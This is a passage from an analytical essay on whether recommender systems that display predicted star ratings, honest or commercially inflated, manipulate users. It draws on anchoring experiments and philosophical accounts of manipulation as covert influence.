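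The measured change in beliefs is also too small to explain the rise in viewing. In the same data, users were about 1 percentage point more likely to watch a film if they expected to rate it one star higher, and 2 to 3 points more likely if they were completely certain rather than completely uncertain. Even for the least certain users, the measured changes in beliefs would add only about 0.1 points, compared with the 1.8 that recommendation added. Aridor and colleagues point out that their test is conservative, because it misses changed expectations among users who watched the film straight away. Recommendation made the difference for fewer than one film in fifty, so these missing cases could account for the whole increase. Prominence could also account for it, because a recommended film appeared in the top row of the homepage, where the user could click on it, and a film in a survey did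 not.

Clicking also matters to the defence. Recommendation raised the chance that a user would visit a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 1.2 per cent, while exposure alone made no difference. The page offered a synopsis, a cast list and a trailer. A user who visits it because of a prediction, then decides based on the trailer, has made up her own mind with better information than before.

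The percentages come from the November 2022 version of the paper. The December 2024 revision is titled *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, and the Centre for Economic Policy Research published a further version in June 2026. Both later abstracts keep the conclusion that information matters more than exposure, and add that recommendations matter particularly for less experienced users. Neither gives figures for the size of the effects.

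MovieLens is non-commercial and does not stream films, so it gains nothing when a user picks one film over another. This makes it a good place to test whether honest predictions inform people. Studies there can't show how much of that information remains when a site earns more from some choices than from others.

### Whose ratings are evidence for whom

Bohren and colleagues tested whether ratings leave people better off, using an outcome that is easier to measure than enjoyment. Like Aridor and colleagues, they registered their experiment in advance. Participants on Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, chose between a safe payment and one of two pop-culture quizzes that paid according to performance.

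In one version, the same quiz was easier for everyone. In the other, one quiz suited people under 30 and the other suited people over 50. Where participants could see ratings, they took part one at a time, in 14 sequences of 30 people for each version. Each participant saw each quiz's average star rating from earlier participants and the number of ratings.

When everyone found the same quiz easier, ratings raised earnings, mainly because they led more people to choose that quiz. When the age groups differed, ratings redistributed earnings without changing the average. If the early ratings happened to favour the quiz that suited younger people, younger participants gained relative to older ones, and the reverse happened if they favoured the other quiz. The ratings were genuine, but the average rating was poor evidence for anyone whose abilities differed from those of the people who had produced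 it.

Showing participants only the ratings from their own age group raised earnings in the mixed market, and so did replacing ratings with a personal recommendation. An algorithm based this recommendation on each participant's age, gender, confidence and attitude to risk. The second result supports the defence because a displayed prediction is also personal. The prediction Cara sees uses her own past ratings, so it should be better evidence for her than the crowd's average when tastes differ.

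But among participants who picked the quiz that suited them, those who had followed the algorithm's version of the market earned less than those who saw ratings from their own age group. Bohren and colleagues suggest that this was because the algorithm had learned only from people who chose to take each quiz, and they were not typical of everyone. Real recommender systems share this weakness, since film ratings, for example, come from people who chose to watch the film.

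Bohren and colleagues also warn against treating the size of the gains as typical, since their participants knew little about the quizzes before seeing any ratings. The experiment does establish that people can benefit from following others' ratings, and that whether they benefit depends on who gave the ratings.

### Learning about a show after watching it

The defence is most plausible when the viewer hasn't seen the film. In the sitcom experiment, however, a predicted rating shown after the episode still shifted viewers' ratings by 0.18 stars for each displayed star. Those viewers already knew what the episode was like, so it is hard to see what they could have learned about it from a prediction.

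One reply is that viewers were unsure how to use the scale. A viewer can know how funny she found an episode and still not know whether that is a 3 or a 3.5. A prediction based on her past ratings reflects how she has used the scale before, so it could help her rate consistently. On this account, however, she learns nothing about the show, and the prediction changes her rating but not her enjoyment. The reply also cannot explain the whole effect. Adomavicius and colleagues tried different ways of displaying predictions and found that the match between the prediction scale and the rating scale accounted for part of the effect, but no display removed it.

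Another reply is that even a fresh impression may be unreliable, perhaps because the viewer was tired or watched with someone who talked throughout. An outside forecast can correct for this if the rating is meant to record how much she generally likes this kind of show, as the estimate of 0.21 assumed. But there is nothing to correct if the rating is meant to record how much she enjoyed this episode tonight, since the tiredness or the talking did affect her enjoyment. Most services do not tell users which kind of rating they want.

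Even where this reply works and it is reasonable for Cara to move her estimate toward the prediction, reporting that estimate can be unhelpful to the service. Suppose the system predicts 3.0 stars and her own impression is 2.0. If she gives the prediction a weight of 0.35, she settles on 2.35, which may well be her best estimate of her taste. But the service already has its own forecast, and it asks for her rating to find out where that forecast is wrong. If she submits 2.35, the system records an error of 0.65 stars instead of 1. Similarly, a witness who has read the other witnesses' statements may have a more accurate idea of what happened but still be less useful to the court.

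### Responding reasonably to invented ratings

The sitcom experiment also poses a problem for this view, because the predictions it displayed were invented and so contained no information about how much a participant would like the episode. If participants' ratings still moved towards those predictions, one might conclude that participants were not learning anything from them.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because whether a response is reasonable depends on the evidence a person has, and participants had no way of knowing that the number was random. They had just rated shows from a long list, and then read that a recommender system had predicted their rating. A driver who follows a road sign that vandals have turned round has not reasoned badly, even though she ends up in the wrong town. People who respond to false evidence of this kind have been deceived, and the fault lies with whoever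 supplied it.

This defends the participants' judgement but weakens the original claim that a displayed prediction is information, because an invented prediction is misinformation. One can still argue that people treat predictions as information, and that doing so is sensible as long as most predictions are honest. But that argument does not justify displaying a false prediction. It makes the deception look worse, because the deception takes advantage of people's good sense.

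Also, the reply shows only that a reasonable person could have responded as the participants did, not that the participants responded for good reasons. Tversky and Kahneman's participants moved their estimates towards a number from a wheel they could see was random, so people sometimes follow numbers with no evidence behind them. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could tell viewers that a displayed rating is random and see whether it still affects them. A viewer who treats ratings as information should then give it no weight. None of the three laboratory studies did this. The closest they came was describing the system as tentative, but the groups were too small to show whether that reduced the rating's effect.

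Averages may also hide people who respond unreasonably to predictions. In the joke experiment, some people seem to have ignored the displayed numbers, while others followed them closely. Everyone saw predictions from the same system, so if they all responded reasonably, these differences would have to come from how well each person knew their own sense of humour. That probably explains some of the differences, but it would be surprising if it explained all of them.

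### What the defence implies for the five cases

The defence works best when the system displays the rating it actually predicts. The system forecasts that Cara will give a film 3.0 and shows her 3.0. If she would otherwise have given it 4, she has some reason to reconsider. She might give the number too much weight, but that would be her mistake about the evidence, and the service has told her nothing false.

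When the prediction is mistaken, her response is just as reasonable, but the evidence is bad. The service displays 4.5 sincerely, as a weather service might forecast sun on a day when it rains. A defender would call this an error, not manipulation, though the service may be careless if it could easily have caught the mistake.

Inflated prediction is different because the seller deceives Cara, although she sees the same screen and reasons in the same way. The seller's forecast is 3.0, but it tells her 4.5. Defenders can disagree about whether this is also manipulation, but they can't defend it as information, because the seller has withheld its real forecast and shown her a false one.

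When a score's inflation is disclosed, what a consumer can learn from the score depends on how much detail the notice gives. If she learns that the seller has added 1.5 stars, she can subtract them and recover the forecast exactly. If she learns only that commercial aims raise the score, she knows that 4.5 is too high but not by how much. She can still learn something from it. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) presents an economic model in which an inflated policy recommends a product to some of the picky consumers it does not suit. If the product suits half of them, and the seller recommends it to all of that half and to 40 per cent of the rest, a picky consumer who gets the recommendation has a 50 in 70 chance, or 71 per cent, of a good match. That is better than the 50 per cent she started with, though worse than the certainty an honest policy would give her.

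With a vague notice, an inflated prediction is weak evidence rather than a lie, and Cara should give it less weight. Disclosed inflation is therefore a good test of the defence. If people who have read and understood the notice still move as far toward the prediction as they did without it, their response is larger than the information justifies.

Learned inflation involves no lie at the start, because nobody decided to display a false number. The difficulty for the defence is that the number is no longer a forecast. Training a system to predict ratings would correct a score of 4.5 if viewers kept giving the film 3, but a system trained on sales will keep the 4.5 for as long as it sells films. The label beside the number, "we think you would give this", is then false whatever anyone intended. Until the company finds out, a defender would treat this much like the mistaken prediction, with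 the added criticism that the company should have expected it. If the company keeps the label after learning what the score measures, it is deceiving the viewer.

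## The view that some shaping is unavoidable

A displayed prediction can inform Cara about her taste only if she already has one. In a second defence of recommendation, proponents question whether she does. They argue that people construct many of their preferences when they have to choose or answer, so there is often no finished preference for a recommender to distort. They add that any display would affect the answer, so affecting it can't by itself be manipulation.

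### Preferences formed on the spot

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic did much to establish the first step. In experiments in the early 1970s, they offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a modest prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Someone who already had a fixed value in mind for each bet would rank them the same way both times. The usual explanation is that people work out their answer when asked, and weigh the odds and the prize differently depending on the question.

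Rating a film may be similar. When film B ends, Cara may know that she liked the lead actor and was bored by the last half hour, but those reactions don't determine a number of stars. She has to decide how much the last half hour counts. If the site shows 4.5 while she is deciding, the number may help form her rating, but it doesn't replace one she already had.

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, provides the best-known evidence of how far this can go (reprinted in Lichtenstein and Slovic's collection *The Construction of Preference*). The experimenters showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product at that price. Then the students stated the highest price they would pay for each product.

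The answers could have real consequences. A random device decided whether a sale would depend on the student's yes or no or on the stated maximum. In the second case it also drew a price, and the student bought the product at that price if it was no higher than the maximum. Under this rule it pays to be truthful, because overstating risks a bad purchase and understating risks missing a good one. These were the average maximum prices for four of the products:

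| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth of students | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

Students with the highest numbers were willing to pay about three and a half times as much for the keyboard as students with the lowest. Yet more than 95 per cent valued the keyboard above the trackball, and the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness.

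They explain it by supposing that a person has a range of acceptable prices rather than an exact value. Suppose a student would consider anything from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one, and her number is 25. Both ranges include $25, so her preferences don't determine whether she would buy either wine at that price. If she happens to say yes to the average wine, she must then value the rare wine at more than $25 too, and at more than the average one. Her first answer is largely arbitrary, and she keeps the later ones consistent with it.

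A later experiment in the same paper tested whether the first answer has this special role. Students heard three unpleasant noises. After each one, they considered a hypothetical payment for hearing it again, then named the lowest payment they would accept. The suggested payments rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents for one group and fell from 90 to 50 to 10 for the other. By the third noise, everyone had seen all three amounts. The group that started at 90 cents still asked for 63 cents on average, against 45 for the group that started at 10, even though the last suggestion was 10 cents for the first group and 90 for the second. If the students had treated the amounts as information, the order should not have mattered. They also knew exactly what they were pricing, much as a viewer does when she rates a film she has just watched.

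### How much of a preference is arbitrary?

Evidence that the prices people will pay are arbitrary is not enough to support this defence. A recommender influences which film people choose, and the students were quite firm about which product they preferred. If people have a settled ranking but no settled idea of what each item is worth, a display that changes the ranking distorts a preference they already had.

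The consistent ranking of products is less informative than it looks, though. When 95 per cent of people agree that one product is worth more than another, they may be relying on common knowledge about prices and not on their own tastes. Each student also had a single anchor for all six products, so the anchor could not favour the keyboard over the trackball. Yoon and colleagues later gave participants a different random price for each product and still found significant anchoring. Displayed predictions also differ from film to film, so a seller who inflates only film B's score could move it past film A.

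Another result suggests that at least some evaluations are stable. In another noise experiment, students with higher social security numbers demanded an average of $5.76 to hear the sound again, while those with lower numbers demanded $3.55. Afterwards they ranked the sound among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test. The anchor had no detectable effect on the ranking. The students seem to have had a view of how bad the noise was but no way of converting it into dollars. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same three researchers, reports cases in which people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it, but it claims this only for some experiences.

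Attempts to repeat the shopping experiment have produced very different results. A Swedish replication in 2010 found an effect for five of six products. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), found no significant effect on willingness to pay for any of six products. For the four products most like the original ones, people with the highest anchors offered 8 to 23 per cent less than people with the lowest. Yoon and colleagues found an effect, but a smaller one than in the original experiment. In their first study, students in the top fifth of anchors offered 1.3 to 1.9 times as much as those in the bottom fifth, compared with 2.2 to 3.5 times in the original. Each extra dollar in the anchor raised the average offer by 19 cents.

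People may take a social security number more seriously than the random numbers that Fudenberg and colleagues had participants generate on a computer. Yoon and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which 34 and 15 per cent of participants said they considered their social security numbers informative. But when Yoon and colleagues compared social security numbers with numbers drawn from a deck of cards, they found no significant difference in anchoring. The comparison had only 116 participants, and the confidence interval included a difference almost as large as the anchoring effect itself.

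The meta-analyses also point to a real effect of uncertain size. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) pooled 53 studies of prices people would pay or accept, and described the early findings as strong and the later ones as weaker and less consistent. In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten collected 2,601 effect sizes from anchoring research of all kinds. Judgements made after high and low anchors differed by 0.83 standard deviations on average, a large effect that survived corrections for publication bias. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number and when participants had incentives.

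The social security experiment used an obviously irrelevant number and put real money at stake, so the most dramatic evidence for arbitrary preferences comes from conditions in which anchoring is least dependable. A displayed prediction is more likely to influence people, since it looks relevant and a careless rating usually carries no penalty. But if people follow numbers mainly when the numbers look relevant, they may be treating them as evidence of a taste they already have, as the first defence holds.

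A rival explanation is that preferences seem unstable because people are still learning what they like. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a consumer whose tastes are fixed but who has to discover them by experience. She consumes goods in combination and uses her enjoyment of each combination to estimate how much each good contributed. Her estimates shift as she learns, which produces some of the patterns that psychologists attribute to constructed preferences.

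In this model, a provider can keep a consumer from learning her own tastes without saying anything false. Suppose Cara overestimates how much she likes thrillers by one star and underestimates how much she likes comedies by one star. If a service offers her only films that are half thriller and half comedy, the two errors cancel, so each film is about as good as she expected and she never learns that she is wrong about both genres. The model doesn't prove that real tastes are fixed, but it does mean that people who give unstable answers about what they like may still have preferences that can be distorted.

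### From unavoidable influence to innocent influence

The second step has a close parallel in the debate over nudges. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use that word for subtle, non-coercive influences that help people make better choices. For example, a cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level nudges customers towards it. Some defenders of nudges point out that something has to be at eye level. Similarly, a surgeon describing the risk of an operation has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. They argue that if every way of presenting a choice influences people, deliberately choosing one is not manipulative.

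Jesse and Jannach (2020), in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, apply the idea to recommendation. Ranking a film higher makes it easier to choose, and leaving it off the screen hides it. They also report that no way of presenting options is entirely neutral, because any interface puts them in some order. Even alphabetical order has effects. In the second television experiment, it gave half the participants the same comedy.

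The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its 2026 revision, answers this view with an example. Jones is travelling to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse this bump. Similarly, people's inability to escape all non-rational influence doesn't by itself justify deliberately using it on them. The encyclopedia credits Douglass (2022) and Renzo (2025) with similar arguments.

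A defender could reply that Jones could have kept his elbows in, whereas the cafeteria manager can't avoid influencing her customers. Once she knows the effect of eye-level placement, she acts knowingly whatever she puts there, and even drawing lots would be a way of choosing. That is a fair point, but it doesn't excuse every choice she might make, because she can still decide whether to give the best shelf to the fruit or to the pastries with the highest profit margin, and she can be asked why. The train story doesn't prove that deliberate influence is manipulation either, since someone might bump a stranger on purpose to get the stranger's coat clear of the door. The argument from unavoidability therefore doesn't settle what separates acceptable deliberate influences from manipulative ones.

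Jesse and Jannach note that a nudge, as Thaler and Sunstein define it, is also supposed to benefit the person nudged. They mention airline websites that use the same techniques to sell non-essential extras. On a strict reading of the definition, such uses are not nudges.

### What a site has to show

The argument that some shaping is unavoidable applies better to ranking films than to showing predicted ratings. A site has to put its films in some order, and with thousands of films it has to leave most of them off the first screen. But it can leave out the personal score beside each film, and participants in the control conditions of the anchoring experiments saw none.

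Circumstances affect every rating Cara gives. If the service shows no score, she will rely more on the poster, the reviews or her mood, but she won't be pulled towards a number the service has picked. If the service does show its forecast, the number to show is the one it predicted, so the need to display something doesn't explain why a site that predicts 3.0 would show 4.5.

The service can also let the user judge a film without its prediction in view. The easiest way is to hide the prediction on the screen where she enters her rating. This requires no extra work from her, although it can't undo the effect of a prediction she saw before choosing the film. The service could also ask her how much she expects to like a film before showing its prediction. Someone who thinks preferences are constructed might expect her answer to be worthless, because she would be making it up.

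*You Know What You Will Like*, by Chen, Zheng and Zhu, compares people's predictions of their own film ratings with recommenders' predictions. Between March 2023 and May 2024, MovieLens showed members the titles of films, asked whether they had seen them, and if not, how many stars they expected to give. In 551 cases, from 277 members, the member rated the film at least a day later, and typically after about two months. The members' guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with those ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders the researchers trained.

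The gap between 0.69 and 0.34 makes MovieLens look worse than it is. Most of the films were among the hundred that its system had ranked highest for the member, so its predictions were close together and could do little to distinguish good films from bad ones. In the 60 cases from a broader sample of films, its correlation was 0.54, though the members' was 0.84. When the task was to put one member's films in the right order, the trained recommenders' performance was statistically indistinguishable from the member's.

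Still, a guess made two months earlier could not predict a rating this well if people invented their ratings from nothing when asked. Even after the researchers removed what the film's average and the member's average would predict, the guess had a correlation of 0.63 with what remained, so members were not just repeating general opinion. Copying the site's prediction doesn't explain the result either, because guesses matched it to the half star 14.9 per cent of the time, compared with 13.1 per cent when the researchers paired guesses and predictions at random.

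The later ratings differed from the guesses by only 0.02 stars on average. The correlation alone could not show this, as a believer in coherent arbitrariness could point out, because it measures only relative standing and would be the same if every member's ratings were half a star too high. The ratings may have been at the expected level because these members had settled on a way of using the scale long before. Half of the cases came from members who had already rated at least 471 films, and the ratings of a newcomer who has rated five might be much easier to shift.

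So practised raters, at least, do seem to have tastes that a display could distort, and those tastes are imprecise enough for a display to influence. The guesses missed the later ratings by 0.61 stars on average. A forecast inflated by 1.5 stars would probably move a rating by less than that, between a quarter and half a star, so someone could be nudged that far without noticing anything unusual.

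Making a guess might have shaped the later rating. To check, the researchers looked at 238 films that members said they had not seen but had in fact rated earlier, typically about four years before. The guesses had a correlation of 0.67 with those old ratings, which they can't have influenced. But members might have half-remembered the films, and on these films the machines did at least as well as the members.

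Selection is a more serious worry, because the 551 cases are only 2.1 per cent of all the guesses. Members later rated 10.2 per cent of the films for which they had guessed five stars and 0.6 per cent of those for which they had guessed one. They were also more likely to rate a film when they were surer of their guess. When the researchers gave extra weight to the kinds of guess that rarely led to a rating, the members' correlation rose to 0.75 and their lead remained. That correction assumes that, after accounting for the measured factors, whether someone records a rating doesn't depend on what the rating would be. If people tend not to rate films that turned out better or worse than they expected, the guesses would look more accurate than they were. A study that assigned films to people and recorded every rating would settle the question.

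Asking users first also has a practical drawback, because they left 98.8 per cent of the prompts unanswered. That figure overstates their reluctance, since MovieLens showed each member about 134 prompts on average and roughly one member in seven gave at least one guess. Still, most users would never tell a service what they expected, so the service has a reason to make its own forecasts. It can use them to order the films without displaying them as stars.

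### Verdicts on the five cases

The defence works for an honest prediction. The 3.0 may affect Cara's rating, but so would other displays, so the effect alone is no evidence of manipulation. But the defence doesn't justify showing the number at all, since the service could have left it out. The service has to justify showing it by its usefulness as information.

The service did not aim to move Cara to 4.5, so its mistaken prediction is no more manipulative than an accidental bump on the train.

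A seller that inflates a prediction is in Jones's position. It had to display its films somehow, and it used the occasion to push Cara towards a sale. It also can't appeal to Thaler and Sunstein's argument, because the push is for its own benefit. If Cara had no settled opinion of film B, she would be easier to steer. The seller would not then have distorted an existing preference, but it would still have picked the number that shaped her new one in order to make money.

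Disclosing inflation doesn't make it unavoidable, just as Jones's push would still be optional if he announced it first. If disclosure excuses the seller, it must be because of what it lets Cara understand or resist.

A company whose system learns to inflate the ratings it displays can still be asked why it trained the system on sales when it could have trained it to predict ratings. The defence that some shaping is unavoidable might seem to fit this case well, since nobody aimed at 4.5 and any trained system will display something. But although the company had to use some training target, just as some bumping was unavoidable on the train, it chose which one to use.

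## The view that manipulation is hidden influence

Neither defence excuses a seller who forecasts 3.0 stars for Cara and displays 4.5. But an act can be wrong without being manipulative, so whether this is manipulation depends on what manipulation is. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an influential account, defining manipulation as influencing people's decisions on purpose and covertly, by finding and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become so by trying to work out what was affecting her decision.

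On this view, persuasion and coercion both influence people openly. An employee whose boss threatens to fire her knows why she is giving in. Someone who finds out that a colleague secretly steered her feels manipulated, because she didn't understand her own motives at the time.

In 1981 the political theorist Alan Ware described manipulation as influence whose target doesn't know or understand how the manipulator is affecting her choices. Alan Strudler (2005), whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, thought it was enough for manipulation that a chain of events changes someone's behaviour "only because the person is unaware of that chain".

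True information can be used to influence people covertly, just as lies can. A longer article by Susser and the same colleagues, *Online Manipulation* (2019), describes a woman who loves martinis and plans an evening of drinking, though she agrees it is a bad idea. Her friends know she worries about her weight, so they share articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She reads them, suspects nothing and decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues hold that her friends have manipulated her, even though the articles may be accurate and her decision is better by her own standards. They also list anchoring among the tools manipulators can use without outright deception.

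### Why secrecy matters, and why screens suit it

Susser and colleagues object to hidden influence because it undermines autonomy, a person's ability to govern her choices by standards she accepts as her own. It can steer her towards ends she hasn't chosen or make her act for reasons that aren't hers. Suppose a friend asks Cara why she gave film B 3.5 stars. She might praise the lead actor and not mention the 4.5 on the screen, because she doesn't know it affected her rating. Her explanation would then be partly wrong. For Susser and colleagues, the harm lies in how she reached the decision, so it remains even if she loves the film, although a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

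They give three reasons to expect more of this online. Services collect records that reveal each user's weaknesses. Services can also change what each user sees and keep adjusting it as she responds, which isn't possible with a billboard. People also stop noticing an interface once they are used to it, much as they stop noticing their glasses.

All of this could apply to star ratings. In the joke experiment, people varied widely in how closely they followed displayed numbers. A service with someone's full rating history could in principle work out how closely she follows them, and inflate scores only for the people who follow them most. Susser and colleagues think such targeting makes manipulation more worrying, but they don't require it for influence to count as manipulation.

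### What exactly is hidden?

Cara can see the 4.5 on her screen. If manipulation needed a hidden stimulus, such as a subliminal message, no displayed prediction could be manipulative. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in the survey chapter *Online manipulation*, mention that a manipulator might instead hide the intention, the process of influence or the intended outcome. With a displayed prediction, what matters is whether the number's influence on Cara's rating or the seller's purpose in choosing that number is hidden.

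People are poor at noticing when an anchor has influenced them. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) gave students a high number, presented as an ID number. The students said whether it was higher or lower than the number of physicians in the local phone book, then estimated the number of physicians. Those who reported that the ID number had no effect on them still estimated 365 on average, compared with 219 among students who saw no number.

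The seller's purpose is hidden in a more ordinary way. The label reads "we think you would give this 4.5 stars", and Cara has no reason to suspect that the sales department chose the number.

The pull and the purpose are usually both hidden, but sometimes only one is. Suppose Cara has read about anchoring and notices the 4.5 pulling her own rating up, but believes it is a real forecast. The seller hasn't manipulated her if manipulation requires a hidden pull, but it has if a hidden purpose is enough. Now suppose she works in marketing and assumes that every shop pads its scores, but doesn't realise that her own rating has moved. The seller has then manipulated her by the first standard but not by the second.

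The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that hiddenness is too hard to spell out to serve as a definition of manipulation. If a government puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packets, must it also explain the psychology that makes them effective? Susser and colleagues reply that it needn't, because people can guess why the warnings are there and roughly how they work. Hidden influences, by contrast, defeat assumptions people can normally rely on. If the real reason for the warnings was that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to drive smokers towards drink, the public would rightly feel manipulated, even though the packets would look the same.

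By this standard, the inflated prediction is manipulation because its purpose is hidden. Cara assumes that a number with that label is a forecast, as smokers assume that a health warning is about health, and the seller has made her assumption false. But Susser and colleagues also call it plausibly manipulative to put healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. The purpose there is benign, and customers mainly fail to notice how the food's position affects their choice. If an unnoticed effect is enough for manipulation in the cafeteria, it's hard to see why it isn't enough when a prediction is honest.

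### The unnoticed pull of an honest number

An honest predicted rating of 3.0 probably influences viewers too, and they may never notice. The account therefore seems too broad, since it may imply that every service that displays predictions manipulates its users.

Susser and colleagues can reply that the influencer must intend the influence to be hidden. People expect to be unaware of some causes of their judgements, but they don't expect anyone to be secretly arranging those causes. An honest service shows Cara its forecast so that she can consider it, and doesn't need her to overlook its effect. The requirement of exploitation also suggests that the forecast isn't manipulative. Susser and colleagues don't regard nutrition labels as manipulative, because the labels help shoppers deliberate and don't take advantage of a bias, and an honest forecast is much like a nutrition label. However,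 *Online Manipulation* treats exploitation as the means of hidden influence, not as a strict condition, so the reply has to depend mainly on intention.

If hidden influence counts as manipulation only when it is intended, showing users a true number can still be manipulative. Anchoring moves users' ratings towards the predictions they see, which makes a recommender system look more accurate than it is. Suppose a service knew this and put its genuine predictions on the rating screen to improve the accuracy figures in its advertising. Every prediction would be honest, but the service would be relying on an influence it expected users not to notice. The hidden-influence view implies that this is manipulation, which seems right.

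But outsiders can rarely tell this service from an innocent one. Susser and colleagues suggest judging the strategy instead of the individual episode, by asking whether the influencer tried to conceal it, whether it exploits weaknesses and how closely it targets people. This helps when a company's internal documents have leaked, but less when a company simply displays its forecasts.

### Manipulation in the open

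Nagging and guilt trips create the opposite problem, because they are open yet most people would call them manipulative. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, collects several such cases. In one, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She may see exactly what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. In an example of Klenk's own, Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why they are there and tries to ignore them, but she begins to wonder whether she should have children after all.

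Susser and colleagues deny that open influences like these are manipulation. They imagine friends who parade martinis in front of someone who shouldn't drink. They say her friends have coerced her if she can't resist, and that she has merely acted for a bad reason if she can resist but doesn't.

This doesn't work well for nagging. A parent who buys a teenager a phone to get some peace has not been coerced, and saying the parent "acted for a bad reason" leaves out that the teenager wore the parent down. Susser and colleagues could narrow their claim and say they are defining one important kind of manipulation. That would do little harm to their account of star ratings, since a number beside a film isn't much like nagging. Zaire's case is harder to set aside, because a viewer might know about inflated scores and still drift towards them.

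Klenk also objects that, on this account, manipulation disappears as soon as the target finds out. If Cara sees through the 4.5, the seller hasn't manipulated her, although it has treated her as it treats everyone else. Klenk thinks that whether an act is manipulative should depend on what the manipulator does, not on how alert the victim is.

The objection is weaker than it looks, because attempts to deceive can fail in the same way. Someone who tells a lie that nobody believes has still lied, even though no one was deceived. Similarly, the seller tried to manipulate Cara and failed, and we can blame it for trying.

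### Secrecy about intentions

Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield hold that manipulators hide their intentions. Belohrad (2019) claims that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. For Whitfield (2020), a manipulator tries to change what someone wants or does by methods that "obscure and render deniable" the manipulator's intentions towards that person.

Both versions fit star ratings. The seller who displays 4.5 presents the number as a forecast while trying to raise sales. An honest service doesn't misrepresent what it is doing, so the unnoticed influence of its 3.0 is no longer a problem. The seller also has deniability, because an inflated score looks like a mistaken one. If Cara complained, the seller could say that its algorithm had misjudged her taste.

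These versions need a limit, however. An honest service also wants to keep its subscribers, and it doesn't say so beside the star ratings. If any unstated motive were enough, even accurate forecasts would be manipulative. A reasonable limit would be to count only motives that should change how Cara interprets the rating, which would exclude wanting to keep her subscription by predicting well.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that many manipulators make their intentions obvious. A teenager who nags for a phone obviously wants the phone, and adolescents who press a friend to smoke obviously want him to smoke. Whitfield replies that manipulators need only be able to deny their intentions plausibly, but nagging doesn't seem to depend on that. So manipulation in general doesn't require hidden intentions either, even if the inflating seller's intentions are hidden.

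### Does telling people cure the problem?

If secrecy is what makes an inflated prediction manipulative, a notice should help. In the disclosed case, users can learn the seller's purpose, so on Belohrad's version they should no longer be manipulated. On the version of Susser and colleagues, it depends on whether the influence is still hidden. *Online Manipulation* argues that once people know someone is trying to influence them, they weigh that fact like any other consideration. Experiments on anchoring cast some doubt on this psychological claim.

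The phone-book experiment was mainly a test of warnings. All 408 students said they knew little about the number of local physicians. Some read a warning that a number in a person's head can affect later answers and that they should try to prevent this. The researchers varied what the warning said and when students read it.

| What students had seen when they answered | Mean estimate |
|---|---|
| No ID number | 219 |
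| ID number, no warning yet | 745 |
| ID number, after a general warning that large numbers raise estimates | 487 |
| ID number, after a warning that this number might raise their estimates | 539 |
| ID number, then the same specific warning | 501 |
| ID number, after a false warning that large numbers lower estimates | 641 |

Every group that saw the ID number gave significantly higher final estimates than the control group. The students who averaged 745 read a warning afterwards and could revise their answers. They lowered their estimates, but not to the level of the control group's.

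The warnings did make some difference, since students who read the false one gave higher estimates than those who read a correct one before answering. If we take 745 as the unwarned estimate, the ID number raised answers by 526 without a warning and by 268 to 320 with a correct one, so the correct warnings removed between two-fifths and half of the effect. This range is only a rough guide because the estimates were heavily skewed and the researchers found no significant differences between individual groups that had seen the number. In a smaller experiment, offering dinner for two for the most accurate answer didn't reduce the effect.

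Wilson and colleagues explain that to correct a bias, a person must know about it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over her answer. Their warnings gave the direction but not the size. Students also tended to think that the number affected other people more than themselves, and the kind of warning they read did not affect how much influence they reported on their own answers.

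Later work suggests that the source of the anchor matters. Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, distinguish anchors that people produce themselves from anchors that someone else provides. For example, someone estimating the freezing point of vodka may start from the freezing point of water and adjust. Warnings led people to adjust further from starting points like this, but not from numbers that the experimenters had provided. The experiment had only 48 participants, but a displayed prediction is also an anchor provided by someone else, so the result suggests that notices may do little to reduce its influence.

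Reasons to reject a number may work better than warnings about bias. *Magic of Figures*, a working paper, cites research in which anchoring weakened when people received good arguments against the anchor or had to think of some themselves. A notice about inflated scores is at least the beginning of such an argument, because it gives Cara a reason to distrust the 4.5. The students already had no reason to trust an ID number, so a notice might help Cara more than the warnings helped them, by removing whatever part of the rating's influence came from trust. The sitcom experiment was too small to show how large that part is.

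If a notice worked only as well as the phone-book warnings, her rating would still be somewhat inflated. A displayed 4.5 probably adds a quarter to half a star, and the notice would reduce that to somewhere between an eighth and a third.

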